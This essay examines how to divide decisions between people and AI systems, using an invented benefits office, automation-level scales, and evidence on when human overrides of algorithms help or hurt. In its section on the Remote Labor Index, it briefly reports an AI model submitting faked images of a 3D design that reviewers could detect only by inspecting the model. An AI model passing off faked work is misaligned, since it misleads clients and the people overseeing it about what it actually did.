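# Dividing Decisions Between People and AI Systems: Who Sets Goals, Who Sets Limits and Who Can Override

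## The parts of a decision and who can hold them

Function allocation is the division of a task between people and machines. The term comes from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, where researchers first worked on the problem for air traffic control. The same problem now arises wherever an organisation gives an AI system a share in a decision, as when a hospital uses one to read scans or a software firm hands whole jobs to an AI agent (a program that carries out a series of actions on its own). Someone has to decide what the system should aim for, what it must leave alone, which cases go to a person and who has the final say when the person and the system disagree. Many of these arrangements let a person overrule the system. Their safety often depends on whether people can use that power well, which is an empirical question.

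In this invented example, a public office receives 10,000 claims for a welfare benefit each month. An AI system reads each claim and recommends granting or refusing it, and a case officer then approves or replaces the recommendation. In 4% of claims, the system wrongly recommends refusing someone who qualifies or paying someone who does not. That makes 400 wrong recommendations a month and 9,600 right ones, and nobody in the office knows in advance which ones are wrong.

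### Eight parts

Deciding a single claim involves at least eight parts, and each can go to a different holder.

| Part | When a person holds it | When the AI system holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the aim | Legislators and managers decide whom the benefit is for | The system infers from past files what a good decision looks like |
| Setting limits | A manager forbids any refusal without an officer's approval | The system picks its own cut-off for passing doubtful claims to an officer |
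| Gathering facts | An officer telephones the employer | The system pulls payroll and tax records |
| Analysing them | An officer works out the household's income | The system works it out and flags a mismatch |
| Choosing | An officer grants or refuses | The system grants or refuses |
| Acting | An officer sends the letter and starts the payment | The system does both |
| Reviewing | A senior officer rereads a sample of files | A second program checks every file for contradictions |
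| Answering for the result | The head of the office explains the decision to a tribunal and repays what the office owes | The system can supply a record of what it did, and little else |

Most of these parts can be shared. The system can pull the tax records while the officer rings the employer, and a manager can set a limit that the system then applies to each claim. The last row is different because a program has no money to repay and no post to lose, so a person or an organisation ends up answering for parts of the decision that they never held. In *Automation as alien*, Thomas Sheridan (2014), an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who spent decades on automation in aircraft, observed that responsibility is usually unclear when something goes wrong between a crew and its automation. He wanted developers to adopt a policy that clearly allocates authority and responsibility.

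The first two rows are easy to overlook because somebody has already settled them by the time a claim reaches an officer. Sheridan's account of "supervisory control", his term for a person directing an automated system, puts them at the start of the supervisor's job. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), which applies the account to programmers who supervise AI coding agents, sets out five stages. The supervisor plans (settles goals, constraints and a strategy), teaches (turns the plan into instructions), monitors, intervenes and learns. A short loop runs from intervening back to teaching, and a longer one runs through learning back to planning. Suppose an officer notices that the system keeps refusing seasonal workers. She can correct the claim in front of her, but to help next month's claimants she has to get the system's instructions changed or get her managers to reconsider whom the benefit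 is meant to reach.

### The Fitts list and Licklider's partnership

The best-known early answer to which parts should go to people and which to machines dates from 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors wrote a report on air navigation and traffic control for the US National Research Council. The report included a list of eleven statements, which *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints in full. Six describe what people appeared to do better than machines: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant piece at the right moment, reasoning inductively (from cases to a rule), and exercising judgement. The other five describe what machines did better: responding quickly and applying great force smoothly,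 doing routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the list implies automating whatever machines do better and leaving the rest to people.

Fitts and his colleagues qualified their list. Both halves compare people with "present-day machines", and they warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". They accepted that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might also affect the choice between person and machine. They also raised the worry about overrides at the start of the subject, urging great caution about assuming that a person can monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it breaks down.

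Nine years later the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed a closer partnership. People would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria and evaluate the results. Computers would do the "routinizable work" in between, turning hypotheses into models, testing the models against data and plotting the graphs. His evidence, which he admitted was modest, was a record of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, including hours spent plotting graphs whose meaning was obvious once he had drawn them.

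Licklider also gave people the job of handling very improbable situations, which matters a good deal for the benefits office. He reasoned that each such situation is rare, but their probabilities add up to something "often much too large to neglect". He contrasted his partnership with what he called semi-automatic systems, which engineers had meant to automate fully and where the remaining people did whatever had proved infeasible to automate. An officer who approves recommendations all day is closer to working in a semi-automatic system. She evaluates, as Licklider wanted, but she doesn't set the goals or the criteria.

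Licklider did not think the division was permanent. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years", but conceded that machines might eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions. The period of partnership, he wrote, might last 10 years or 500. In its section on language, *Man–Computer Symbiosis* also says that instructions to computers specify courses of action, while instructions to people specify goals. That contrast has since weakened, because users of today's AI agents routinely give them a goal and let them choose how to reach it.

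### Is a list the right tool?

Sheridan called the Fitts list "well out of date", since sensors and computers now exceed people on many of the attributes that Fitts gave to people. People surveyed by De Winter and Hancock (2015) for *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* also rated machines above humans on detection, perception and long-term memory, three of the six entries in the human column. These ratings show how far public opinion has moved from the list, though they don't measure what machines can do.

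Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, objected to dividing work by a list of what people and machines each do better, and updating the list would not meet their objection. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) Dividing work by such a list means assuming that automation is substitution, where the machine takes over one task and everything around that task stays the same. Dekker and Woods argued that automation instead transforms the work, and that people adapt their skills and routines to it. In the benefits office, an officer used to read the file to reach a decision. Now she reads the AI system's recommendation and looks for reasons to doubt it. Checking somebody else's answer is a different task from finding one's own, and a comparison of how well officers and software decide claims would not have covered it. Dekker and Woods wanted designers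 to ask "How do we make them get along together?" instead of "who does what".

By 1962 Fitts himself was calling the list "trivial and somewhat misleading", and he had noticed a paradox in it. If psychologists understood exactly how a person performs a function, engineers could presumably build a machine to perform it as well or better. The human column therefore lists the functions that psychologists cannot yet explain, and it should shrink as they learn more.

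De Winter and Dodou still defend the list. They treat it as a scientific theory and judge it by criteria such as plausibility, simplicity and how widely it applies. They argue that it captures the main regularity of automation, that organisations automate what machines do better and leave the rest to people. They add that theories of teamwork between people and machines, however insightful, give no explicit answer on whether to automate a given function and are hard to prove wrong. The point about explicit answers is fair, because a manager who has read Dekker and Woods still has to decide whether to give the tax records to a person or a machine.

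But De Winter and Dodou defend the list only as an explanation of allocations that people have already made, and say it is not meant to guide engineering decisions. They also argued for its durability partly on the grounds that strong artificial intelligence had not arrived, so people in highly automated systems still found the patterns, reasoned inductively and improvised. That was reasonable in 2011, but the argument is much weaker now that language models do all three in ordinary office work. Comparing people and machines is still useful if it is done afresh for each task and each generation of machine, and followed immediately by Dekker and Woods's question about the job that remains.

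### Levels and stages of automation

The Fitts list sorts whole tasks into two columns. Endsley and Kaber, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), noted that researchers had traditionally studied automation in this either-or way, and that intermediate levels had been discussed as a way to keep the operator involved. The standard scale, which has ten levels, comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The table lists the levels as later writers usually reprint them and shows how the benefits office would work at each level.

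| Level | What the computer does | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The officer reads the file and decides alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The system lists every award the rules could allow |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The system shows the two or three likeliest awards |
| 4 | Suggests one | The system recommends granting or refusing |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The payment starts when the officer clicks "approve" |
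| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The letter goes out after two days unless the officer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The officer gets a notice of each decision |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The officer has to look the decision up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it | The officer hears about the claims the system flags |
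| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | No officer sees the claim |

Sheridan's 2014 version drops level 9 and so has nine steps.

A single number for a whole system leaves out a lot, because a machine may do nearly all of one part of a decision and hardly any of another. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore split the work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing, and acting) and let each stage have its own level. These stages correspond to the middle four rows of the eight-part table above. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives an example of a mixed design in which a program carries out an action the user has chosen (level 10), then only suggests what the user might conclude from the data (level 4).

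The benefits office also mixes levels of automation. Acquiring and analyzing information are both highly automated. The system pulls payroll and tax records for every claim without waiting for anyone, then computes the household's income and compares it with the rules. Choosing is at level 4, because the system makes one recommendation, which the officer can reject. Acting is at level 5, since the system sends the letter and payment once she approves. This arrangement is common in research on AI advice. Many of the systems in the 2025 survey automate the entire analysis and ask users only whether they agree with the result. The survey criticizes this approach for skipping the question of which parts of the task need automation.

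In this layout, the officer makes the choice, but the system has more influence over it than the modest "4" indicates, because she relies on facts the system selected and sums it calculated. If the system missed a payslip, its summary will still look complete. Her control over the choice therefore depends on her access to the two stages before it.

### What the levels leave out

Levels describe the machine but leave the person's job undefined. Level 4 covers both an officer who spends twenty minutes with the file and one who spends ten seconds. It does not specify whether the officer sees the original documents or whether her manager counts her overrides against her. It is therefore unsurprising that the level 4 studies in the 2025 survey reached opposite conclusions on whether experts defer too much to the machine.

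In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning re-examined a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on levels of automation and found that only four had used anyone other than students. They added their own study of licensed nuclear plant operators to those four. Across the five studies, most of the correlations between the level of automation and the operators' performance, workload or grasp of the situation were zero. For routine performance, there was a strong negative relation in one study, a perfect positive one in another and none in the other three. Five studies is a small sample, and Jamieson and Skraaning allow that levels may predict results well enough in simple laboratory tasks. For complex work, they see little evidence that a designer can predict the effects of choosing a particular level.

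Some practitioners came to the same view after using the levels. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation working group that found several airlines had based their cockpit policies on fixed levels and later revised them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off in combinations that have no single order from low to high. At a 2014 workshop of petroleum engineers, a software architect from the drilling company Schlumberger asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. Regulators and carmakers have been more receptive to the idea, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the numbered levels of driving automation as proof that such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice.

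A crash that Sheridan describes shows what can happen when a job is left undefined. In 2013 the pilot of Asiana flight 214, descending towards San Francisco, disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This switched the automatic throttle to a mode in which it no longer controlled airspeed, and none of the three people watching the instruments noticed. With neither the automatic throttle nor the crew controlling airspeed, the aircraft slowed, sank and struck the seawall short of the runway.

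Two later proposals try to account for the person's role as well as the machine's. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) sets out the view of the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who measures automation and human control on separate scales, so that a design can be high on both. The benefits system could do all the arithmetic and still let the officer open each source, correct a figure and run the sum again. Shneiderman also names two ways a design can go wrong. In over-automation the machine does much and the person controls little, and in over-control the reverse is true. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues have devised five levels named after the user's role, among them operator, collaborator, consultant and approver, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses these to grade an agent's autonomy. A role is more informative than a number, but it does not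 fully describe the person's job, because "approver" leaves open how much time the approver has and what she can see. The job remains important as the machine improves; Bainbridge (1983) suggested that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be.

### Loops, overrides and two ways of misjudging advice

Regulators and engineers mostly describe the person's role with two phrases. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, as in the benefits office. With a *human on the loop*, the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and may step in, as at level 6, where the officer has two days to stop a letter. Sheridan warned against treating people as simply in or out of the loop. At level 7 in the table, for example, an officer learns of every decision but can act only after it has taken effect.

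An *override* occurs when a person replaces, reverses or stops what an AI system recommended or did, whether or not the person is right. An officer who grants a claim that the system recommended refusing has replaced its recommendation. If the system has already cut off a payment and she restores it, she has reversed an action. A manager who shuts the system down halfway through a batch has stopped one.

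*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much, following it over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgement. It produces two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, the person acts on wrong advice. For example, the system recommends refusal because it has counted one salary twice, and the officer refuses even though both payslips are on her screen. In an *omission error*, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the officer lets a forged tenancy agreement through because she takes the lack of a warning to mean the file is sound. If the payslips in the first example never reached her screen, she had no contrary evidence to neglect, so her mistake was not automation bias and the fault lies with whoever designed the screen.

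The opposite mistake is *under-reliance*, rejecting or discounting AI advice that is right. It attracts less attention, perhaps because an officer who overrules a computer looks conscientious. Suppose the officers catch all 400 wrong recommendations but also overturn 5% of the 9,600 right ones. They finish the month with 480 wrong decisions, 80 more than if they had approved everything unread.

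## Which parts people are still better placed to do

An organisation may give part of a decision to a person because people do that part more accurately than a machine, or because it ought to belong to a person however accurate the machine is. In the benefits office, an officer rings the employer because she learns things from the call that the system would miss. Legislators decide who the benefit is for, and many people would want them to keep deciding that even if a program could draft a better rule. The reason for involving a person affects how long the arrangement should last. A better system can make the officer's call unnecessary, but it doesn't remove the legislators' claim to decide who the benefit is for.

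### What AI systems do without help

Fitts and his colleagues put judgement in the human column of their list, and medical diagnosis is a demanding case of it. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results of a study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. Most medical AI models take in a patient's symptoms, test results and scans all at once. MAI-DxO works step by step, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). It decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination, then orders tests and uses the results to decide whether to order more. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-5, with several AI agents challenging one another's conclusions.

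The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 emergency admissions into simulated step-by-step encounters. On the difficult cases, the system reached the right diagnosis 83.2% of the time, against 36.1% for generalist physicians with textbooks and online references. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports scores of 80.3% and 46.8% on the more typical emergency cases. The "4 times" in that headline is based on a comparison with physicians working without references, who scored 22% on the difficult cases.

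These gaps are large, and the emergency cases make it hard to attribute them to the selection of unusual cases. But the physicians worked alone, whereas in a hospital they could consult specialists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that a simulation cannot establish how patients would fare. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

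Researchers from the same hospital and Harvard Medical School had already tried an older OpenAI model on records of real emergency patients, at three points between triage and admission. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors. Smithsonian Magazine noted that it worked from written documentation alone. Somebody had already examined the patient and chosen what to write down, so the study is good evidence of the model's ability to analyse facts but weak evidence of its ability to gather them.

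Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and the input files, then works alone. Three evaluators compare the result with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equal. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 the record was 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

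A sixteenfold rise in thirteen months is a reason to distrust any fixed list of what people do better. But Mazeika and colleagues excluded from the index projects that require talking to the client, such as tutoring, and jobs done in a team, such as project management. They also excluded physical work and work whose results take time to show, such as improving a website's search ranking. A case officer does several of these kinds of work in a normal week. Even on the projects the index includes, the best agent still fails to match the professional more than half the time.

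Tests on a single employer's own work gave similar results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks from the research group Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The two best models averaged 65%. When Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the employee standard. Epoch's tests required models to find the relevant context and use the right tools, which tidier benchmarks often supply in advance.

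The remaining weaknesses are also getting harder to describe. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged that Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in important areas of many tasks, but no longer because it makes simple errors or invents facts. A manager could once have told officers to look for bad arithmetic and fictitious regulations, but it is now harder to tell them what to check.

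People are still better placed to judge finished work. The Center for AI Safety, which built the index with the company Scale AI, tested whether AI judges could replace its human evaluators. 新智元 reports that the AI judges overrated the work of GPT-5.5 nearly threefold and that of Opus 4.8 about two and a half times, though they ranked the models roughly correctly. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images of its design, which reviewers could discover only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. But AI reviewers can still help improve work when people make the final judgement. In the same round of tests, a second AI agent acted as a demanding critic and sent faulty work back for correction, and the Center credited this loop with turning extra spending into better work.

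### The broken leg

A system can be more accurate than people on average and still lack a fact that a person knows. Psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) gives the classic example. Suppose a formula based on a man's past habits predicts that he will go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, which does not account for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in its data.

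Meehl's broken-leg example supports letting people override a formula, but he worried about how they would use that power. Most of the details that make a case feel exceptional are neither as easy to verify nor as decisive as a broken leg. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones.

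The wider evidence supports the formula. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula or fixed rule. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly more accurate in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. The experts did relatively worse when they had interview data, because knowing more about a person gave them more spurious reasons to make exceptions.

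The benefits office shows how strong a clue has to be. The system is wrong on 4% of claims, so before an officer looks at a file the odds that its recommendation is wrong are 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. If every override turns a wrong decision into a right one or the reverse, she should override only when the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. A clue therefore has to be more than 24 times as common among wrong recommendations as among right ones:

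*share of wrong recommendations with the clue ÷ share of right recommendations with the clue > (1 − e) ÷ e*

Here *e* is the system's error rate. Suppose an officer distrusts files in which the claimant has changed jobs twice in a year. This pattern appears in half of the system's 400 wrong recommendations and 5% of its 9,600 right ones. Overriding the system whenever the pattern appears would correct 200 decisions and spoil 480, even though the pattern is ten times as common among the wrong recommendations. If it appeared in only 1% of the right ones, overriding would correct 200 and spoil 96.

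As the system improves, an officer needs stronger evidence to justify overriding it. At an error rate of 1%, a clue has to be more than 99 times as common among wrong recommendations as among right ones before the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If the officer's knowledge hasn't changed, overrides that used to help may now do harm.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but less evidence is needed to overturn a refusal if a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful payment. If it does four times the harm, and refusals are also wrong 4% of the time, a clue six times as common among wrong refusals as among correct ones is enough. An officer can also make enquiries before deciding. A clue too weak to justify an override may well justify a telephone call to the employer, which can turn a suspicion into something closer to decisive evidence.

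### When people departed from the algorithm

One of the most careful tests of whether overrides help comes from bail decisions, and its results are discouraging. In many US courts, an algorithm scores the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another offence before trial, and the judge may ignore its recommendation. Checking the judge's decision is difficult because nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) addressed this problem by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom release many more people than others. The lenient judges' cases help to show what similar defendants detained by stricter judges would have done if released.

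They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed it on both accuracy and fairness. There was also suggestive evidence that the successful judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and were less prone to overreact to striking events.

Hiring managers did little better. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work, where staff often leave within months. The test graded applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. Introducing the test lengthened the average new hire's stay by about 15%. Managers who more often hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available got workers who left sooner. If these managers had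 been using good private information, their exceptions should have done at least as well as the test's choices. A manager might accept a shorter stay in return for better work, but the researchers found no sign that higher productivity made up for the shorter stays.

Call screeners at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had more success in resisting a model's errors. They decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault fed the model some wrong inputs, so some of the scores displayed were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the screeners' decisions with both the displayed scores and the scores the model should have produced. The screeners had changed their behaviour when the tool was introduced, so they weren't simply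 ignoring it. But they followed its recommendation less often when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

The score did not reflect the allegation, but the screeners could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records themselves, so they could disagree with the score without suspecting a fault. The study measures error against the score the model should have shown, so it is better evidence that people can compensate for a malfunction than that they can spot the mistakes of a model working as designed. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined how people work with a functioning model, using four years of decisions at the same hotline. Following the tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports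 about Black and white children, and the screeners reduced it to 9%. Their effect on accuracy was less clear and depended on how it was measured.

Planners who change software's sales forecasts can make them better or worse, even within the same firm. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies where planners could change the software's initial forecast. In three of the companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help, but small ones often reduced accuracy. Downward changes were much more likely to help than upward ones, which were more often in the wrong direction.

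Planners usually make large changes to a forecast for a specific reason, such as a promotion that the software has no data on. Small changes are more likely to be tinkering, and upward changes may be wishful. Better software seems to have left planners less room to improve forecasts. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) found in *Evaluating Human Behaviour in Response to AI Recommendations for Judgemental Forecasting* that planners' adjustments to a grocery retailer's AI forecasts did not improve accuracy on average. Large upward adjustments were common and often inaccurate, while large downward ones were rarer and generally better.

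The amount of past data matters too. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports results from a car parts retailer. Merchants' overrides of the tool reduced profitability by nearly 6% overall, but raised it for products still in their growth stage, where the tool had little sales history to learn from.

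Across these settings, departing from the algorithm's recommendation helped when people knew a specific fact that the algorithm lacked, or when the algorithm had few comparable cases to draw on. It hurt when people reacted to something vivid, hoped for a better result or adjusted out of habit. Seniority and confidence are poor guides to which kind of departure someone is making. The judges who overrode at random were experienced and had the same formal powers as those who outperformed the algorithm.

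Comparing each override with the algorithm's answer can also miss part of what a score does. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in child protection in which some teams saw a risk score and others did not. Children had fewer hospital stays for injuries when the teams had the score, even though the teams did not simply investigate the cases it rated highest. Seeing the score seems to have helped them direct their attention elsewhere, and the benefit came from the combination of the teams and the score.

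All of these algorithms, however, produced a score or forecast from structured data. They could not read a caller's account of a bruise or a letter from an employer. Language models can, so they can use much of the information that was once available only to people because nobody had put it into a table. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that patients' clinical histories improved radiologists' readings, but a current model could have been given those histories too. People have a more durable advantage in gathering facts that are not yet in any file. For example, an officer who visits a flat where the file lists two tenants may see only one toothbrush, which no analysis of the file would have revealed.

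### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Some questions have no correct answer apart from what a particular person wants, such as whether a patient should choose a longer life with heavy treatment or a shorter one without it. Other people can try to predict the patient's choice, but they are not very good at it. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) found across 16 studies that relatives and other representatives correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences 68% of the time. *Use of a Patient Preference Predictor to Help Make Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Patients* (Rid and Wendler, 2014) proposed a statistical tool to help when a patient can no longer speak, which is a reasonable use of prediction. But even a perfect prediction can't replace asking a patient who can speak, because people form many preferences only while deciding,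 and they are entitled to make choices that surprise those who know them.

Public decisions raise a different question, which is who may impose an answer on people who disagree. In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2008) asked would-be expert rulers, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" John Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, applied the same worry to algorithms. He argued that people must be able to take part in and understand public procedures for those procedures to be legitimate, and that relying on opaque systems can prevent both even if the results improve. The benefits office faces this question when it decides whether a grandparent who looks after a child counts as a parent. A program could model the costs of each answer, but citizens can't vote it out if they dislike its choice.

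A claimant may also want a person to hear her before the office decides. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy those who judge others should be open to judgement themselves, so that each could in principle stand in the other's place. An officer may one day claim a benefit herself, which a program will never do. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, had students work to a target and let some of them comment on it. Students who could comment before the experimenter settled the target thought the procedure fairest, but those who could comment only afterwards still rated it fairer than those who could not comment at all. Being heard matters to people apart from its effect on the result, but an office could exploit that by offering hearings that change nothing.

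The last argument is that a person can be held answerable for a decision. Someone who loses a benefit can reasonably ask for an explanation from a person who acted on the reasons given and will face some consequence if those reasons were bad. A language model can't lose its job, and its justification, however fluent, may not describe how it reached the result. Having a person sign the decision letter doesn't solve this by itself. An officer who approved a recommendation after ten seconds has no reasons of her own to give, so she will have to reconstruct some if the case goes to a tribunal.

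### The cost of a worse human decision

Each of these arguments has to be weighed against the harm that extra mistakes do to people. Suppose officers working from the file without the system would get 7% of claims wrong. The office would then make 700 wrong decisions a month instead of 400. Some of the additional 300 mistakes would leave people without money they were owed, and knowing that a person had refused them would be little comfort.

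Such losses can be very large. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, simulated bail decisions based on a model's ranking of defendants by risk. Compared with judges' actual decisions, the simulated policy could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no rise in crime. The policy would probably perform less well in real courts, but even half that reduction in jailing would keep many people out of jail. Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision-maker and suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision may often serve them better.

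This reply is strongest where everyone agrees on what counts as a right answer. It defeats, or nearly defeats, the argument that an officer should add up payslips by hand for the sake of human dignity. It is much weaker when the question is what to aim for, because nobody can judge a decision's accuracy until someone has settled what it should achieve. Kleinberg's comparison, for instance, assumes that courts should weigh crime against detention and count both in a certain way.

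The arguments for having a person decide also rarely apply to the whole decision. A claimant who wants a hearing needs a person to listen and the power to add new facts to the file, and neither requires that person to redo the system's calculation. Legislators can set the aim without reading any claims. An office can therefore meet most of these demands by using more staff time, while leaving accuracy nearly intact. The risk to accuracy returns if the officer who holds the hearing may also decide freely afterwards. A moving account is the kind of striking event to which most of the bail judges overreacted, so the office would do well to have the officer record what she learned and explain why it changes the result.

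Applied to the eight parts of a decision, the evidence and the arguments point in different directions.

| Part | Current evidence | How durable the human advantage looks |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the aim | Accuracy does not settle it; the case rests on ownership of preferences and on democratic legitimacy | Durable, since better predictions do not confer authority |
| Setting limits | Accuracy matters for forecasting what a limit will cost; deciding which risks to accept is a matter of legitimacy | Durable for the choice of risks, weaker for working out the details |
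| Gathering facts | AI can ask questions and order tests in simulation; the emergency study relied on notes that people had written | Strong for visits, examinations and reluctant witnesses, and shrinking wherever records are digital |
| Analysing them | MAI-DxO far outscored individual physicians, and formulas usually beat experts | Already weak; lasts longest where past cases are few |
| Choosing | Most bail judges' overrides and hiring managers' exceptions made results worse; child-welfare screeners resisted faulty scores | Confined to people with a specific fact the system lacks, and smaller as its error rate falls |
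| Acting | On the Remote Labor Index the best agent went from 2.5% to 41.3% of projects in thirteen months, with client contact and teamwork left out | Shrinking quickly for work at a computer, slower for physical work and work with people |
| Reviewing | AI judges overrated newer models' projects two and a half to three times, though AI critics improved drafts | Real in mid-2026 for complex work, with no obvious reason to last |
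| Answering for the result | A system can supply reasons but bears no consequences | Durable, provided the person had enough control to have reasons to give |

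## Setting the goal the AI works towards

People with the authority to set the aim of a decision can still set it badly. A law may provide a benefit for households in need, but an AI system has to work from something narrower, such as a label on past files or a written instruction. Somebody has to translate the legal aim into that label or instruction.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if a machine acts too fast for people to interfere, they had better be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire" and not an imitation of it. One of his examples was a bottle factory programmed to maximise output. Even if every machine works perfectly, the owner may go bankrupt with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production months earlier.

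In the benefits office, an officer reviews every claim before anything happens, checking the AI's recommendation against the rules and targets the office gave her. This seems safer, but if the target itself is wrong, the recommendation will still look correct. The office therefore has to examine the goal separately from the claims. It needs to name the outcome that matters, choose a measurable stand-in for it, weigh the different kinds of error against each other, decide who has a say, and set a time to review the goal.

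### From an outcome to a stand-in

Two managers in the same office may name different goals, such as "clear the backlog" and "pay everyone who qualifies and nobody else", which would produce different systems. Suppose the office chooses the second. For most old files, nobody knows for certain whether the claimant qualified, so the office can't train or test a system on that goal directly and has to use something it did record.

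A system trained on past decisions learns to agree with the officers, including where they were wrong. Successful appeals seem a better target because a tribunal has examined those cases, but claimants who are very ill or who read the language poorly may never appeal, so refusing them would look safe in the office's records.

A health programme in the United States made a mistake of this kind on a very large scale. Health systems there use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one that affected millions of patients. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care. This seemed reasonable because sicker people usually cost more to treat and hospitals bill for almost everything they do. But health systems spend less on Black patients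 than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs.

As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

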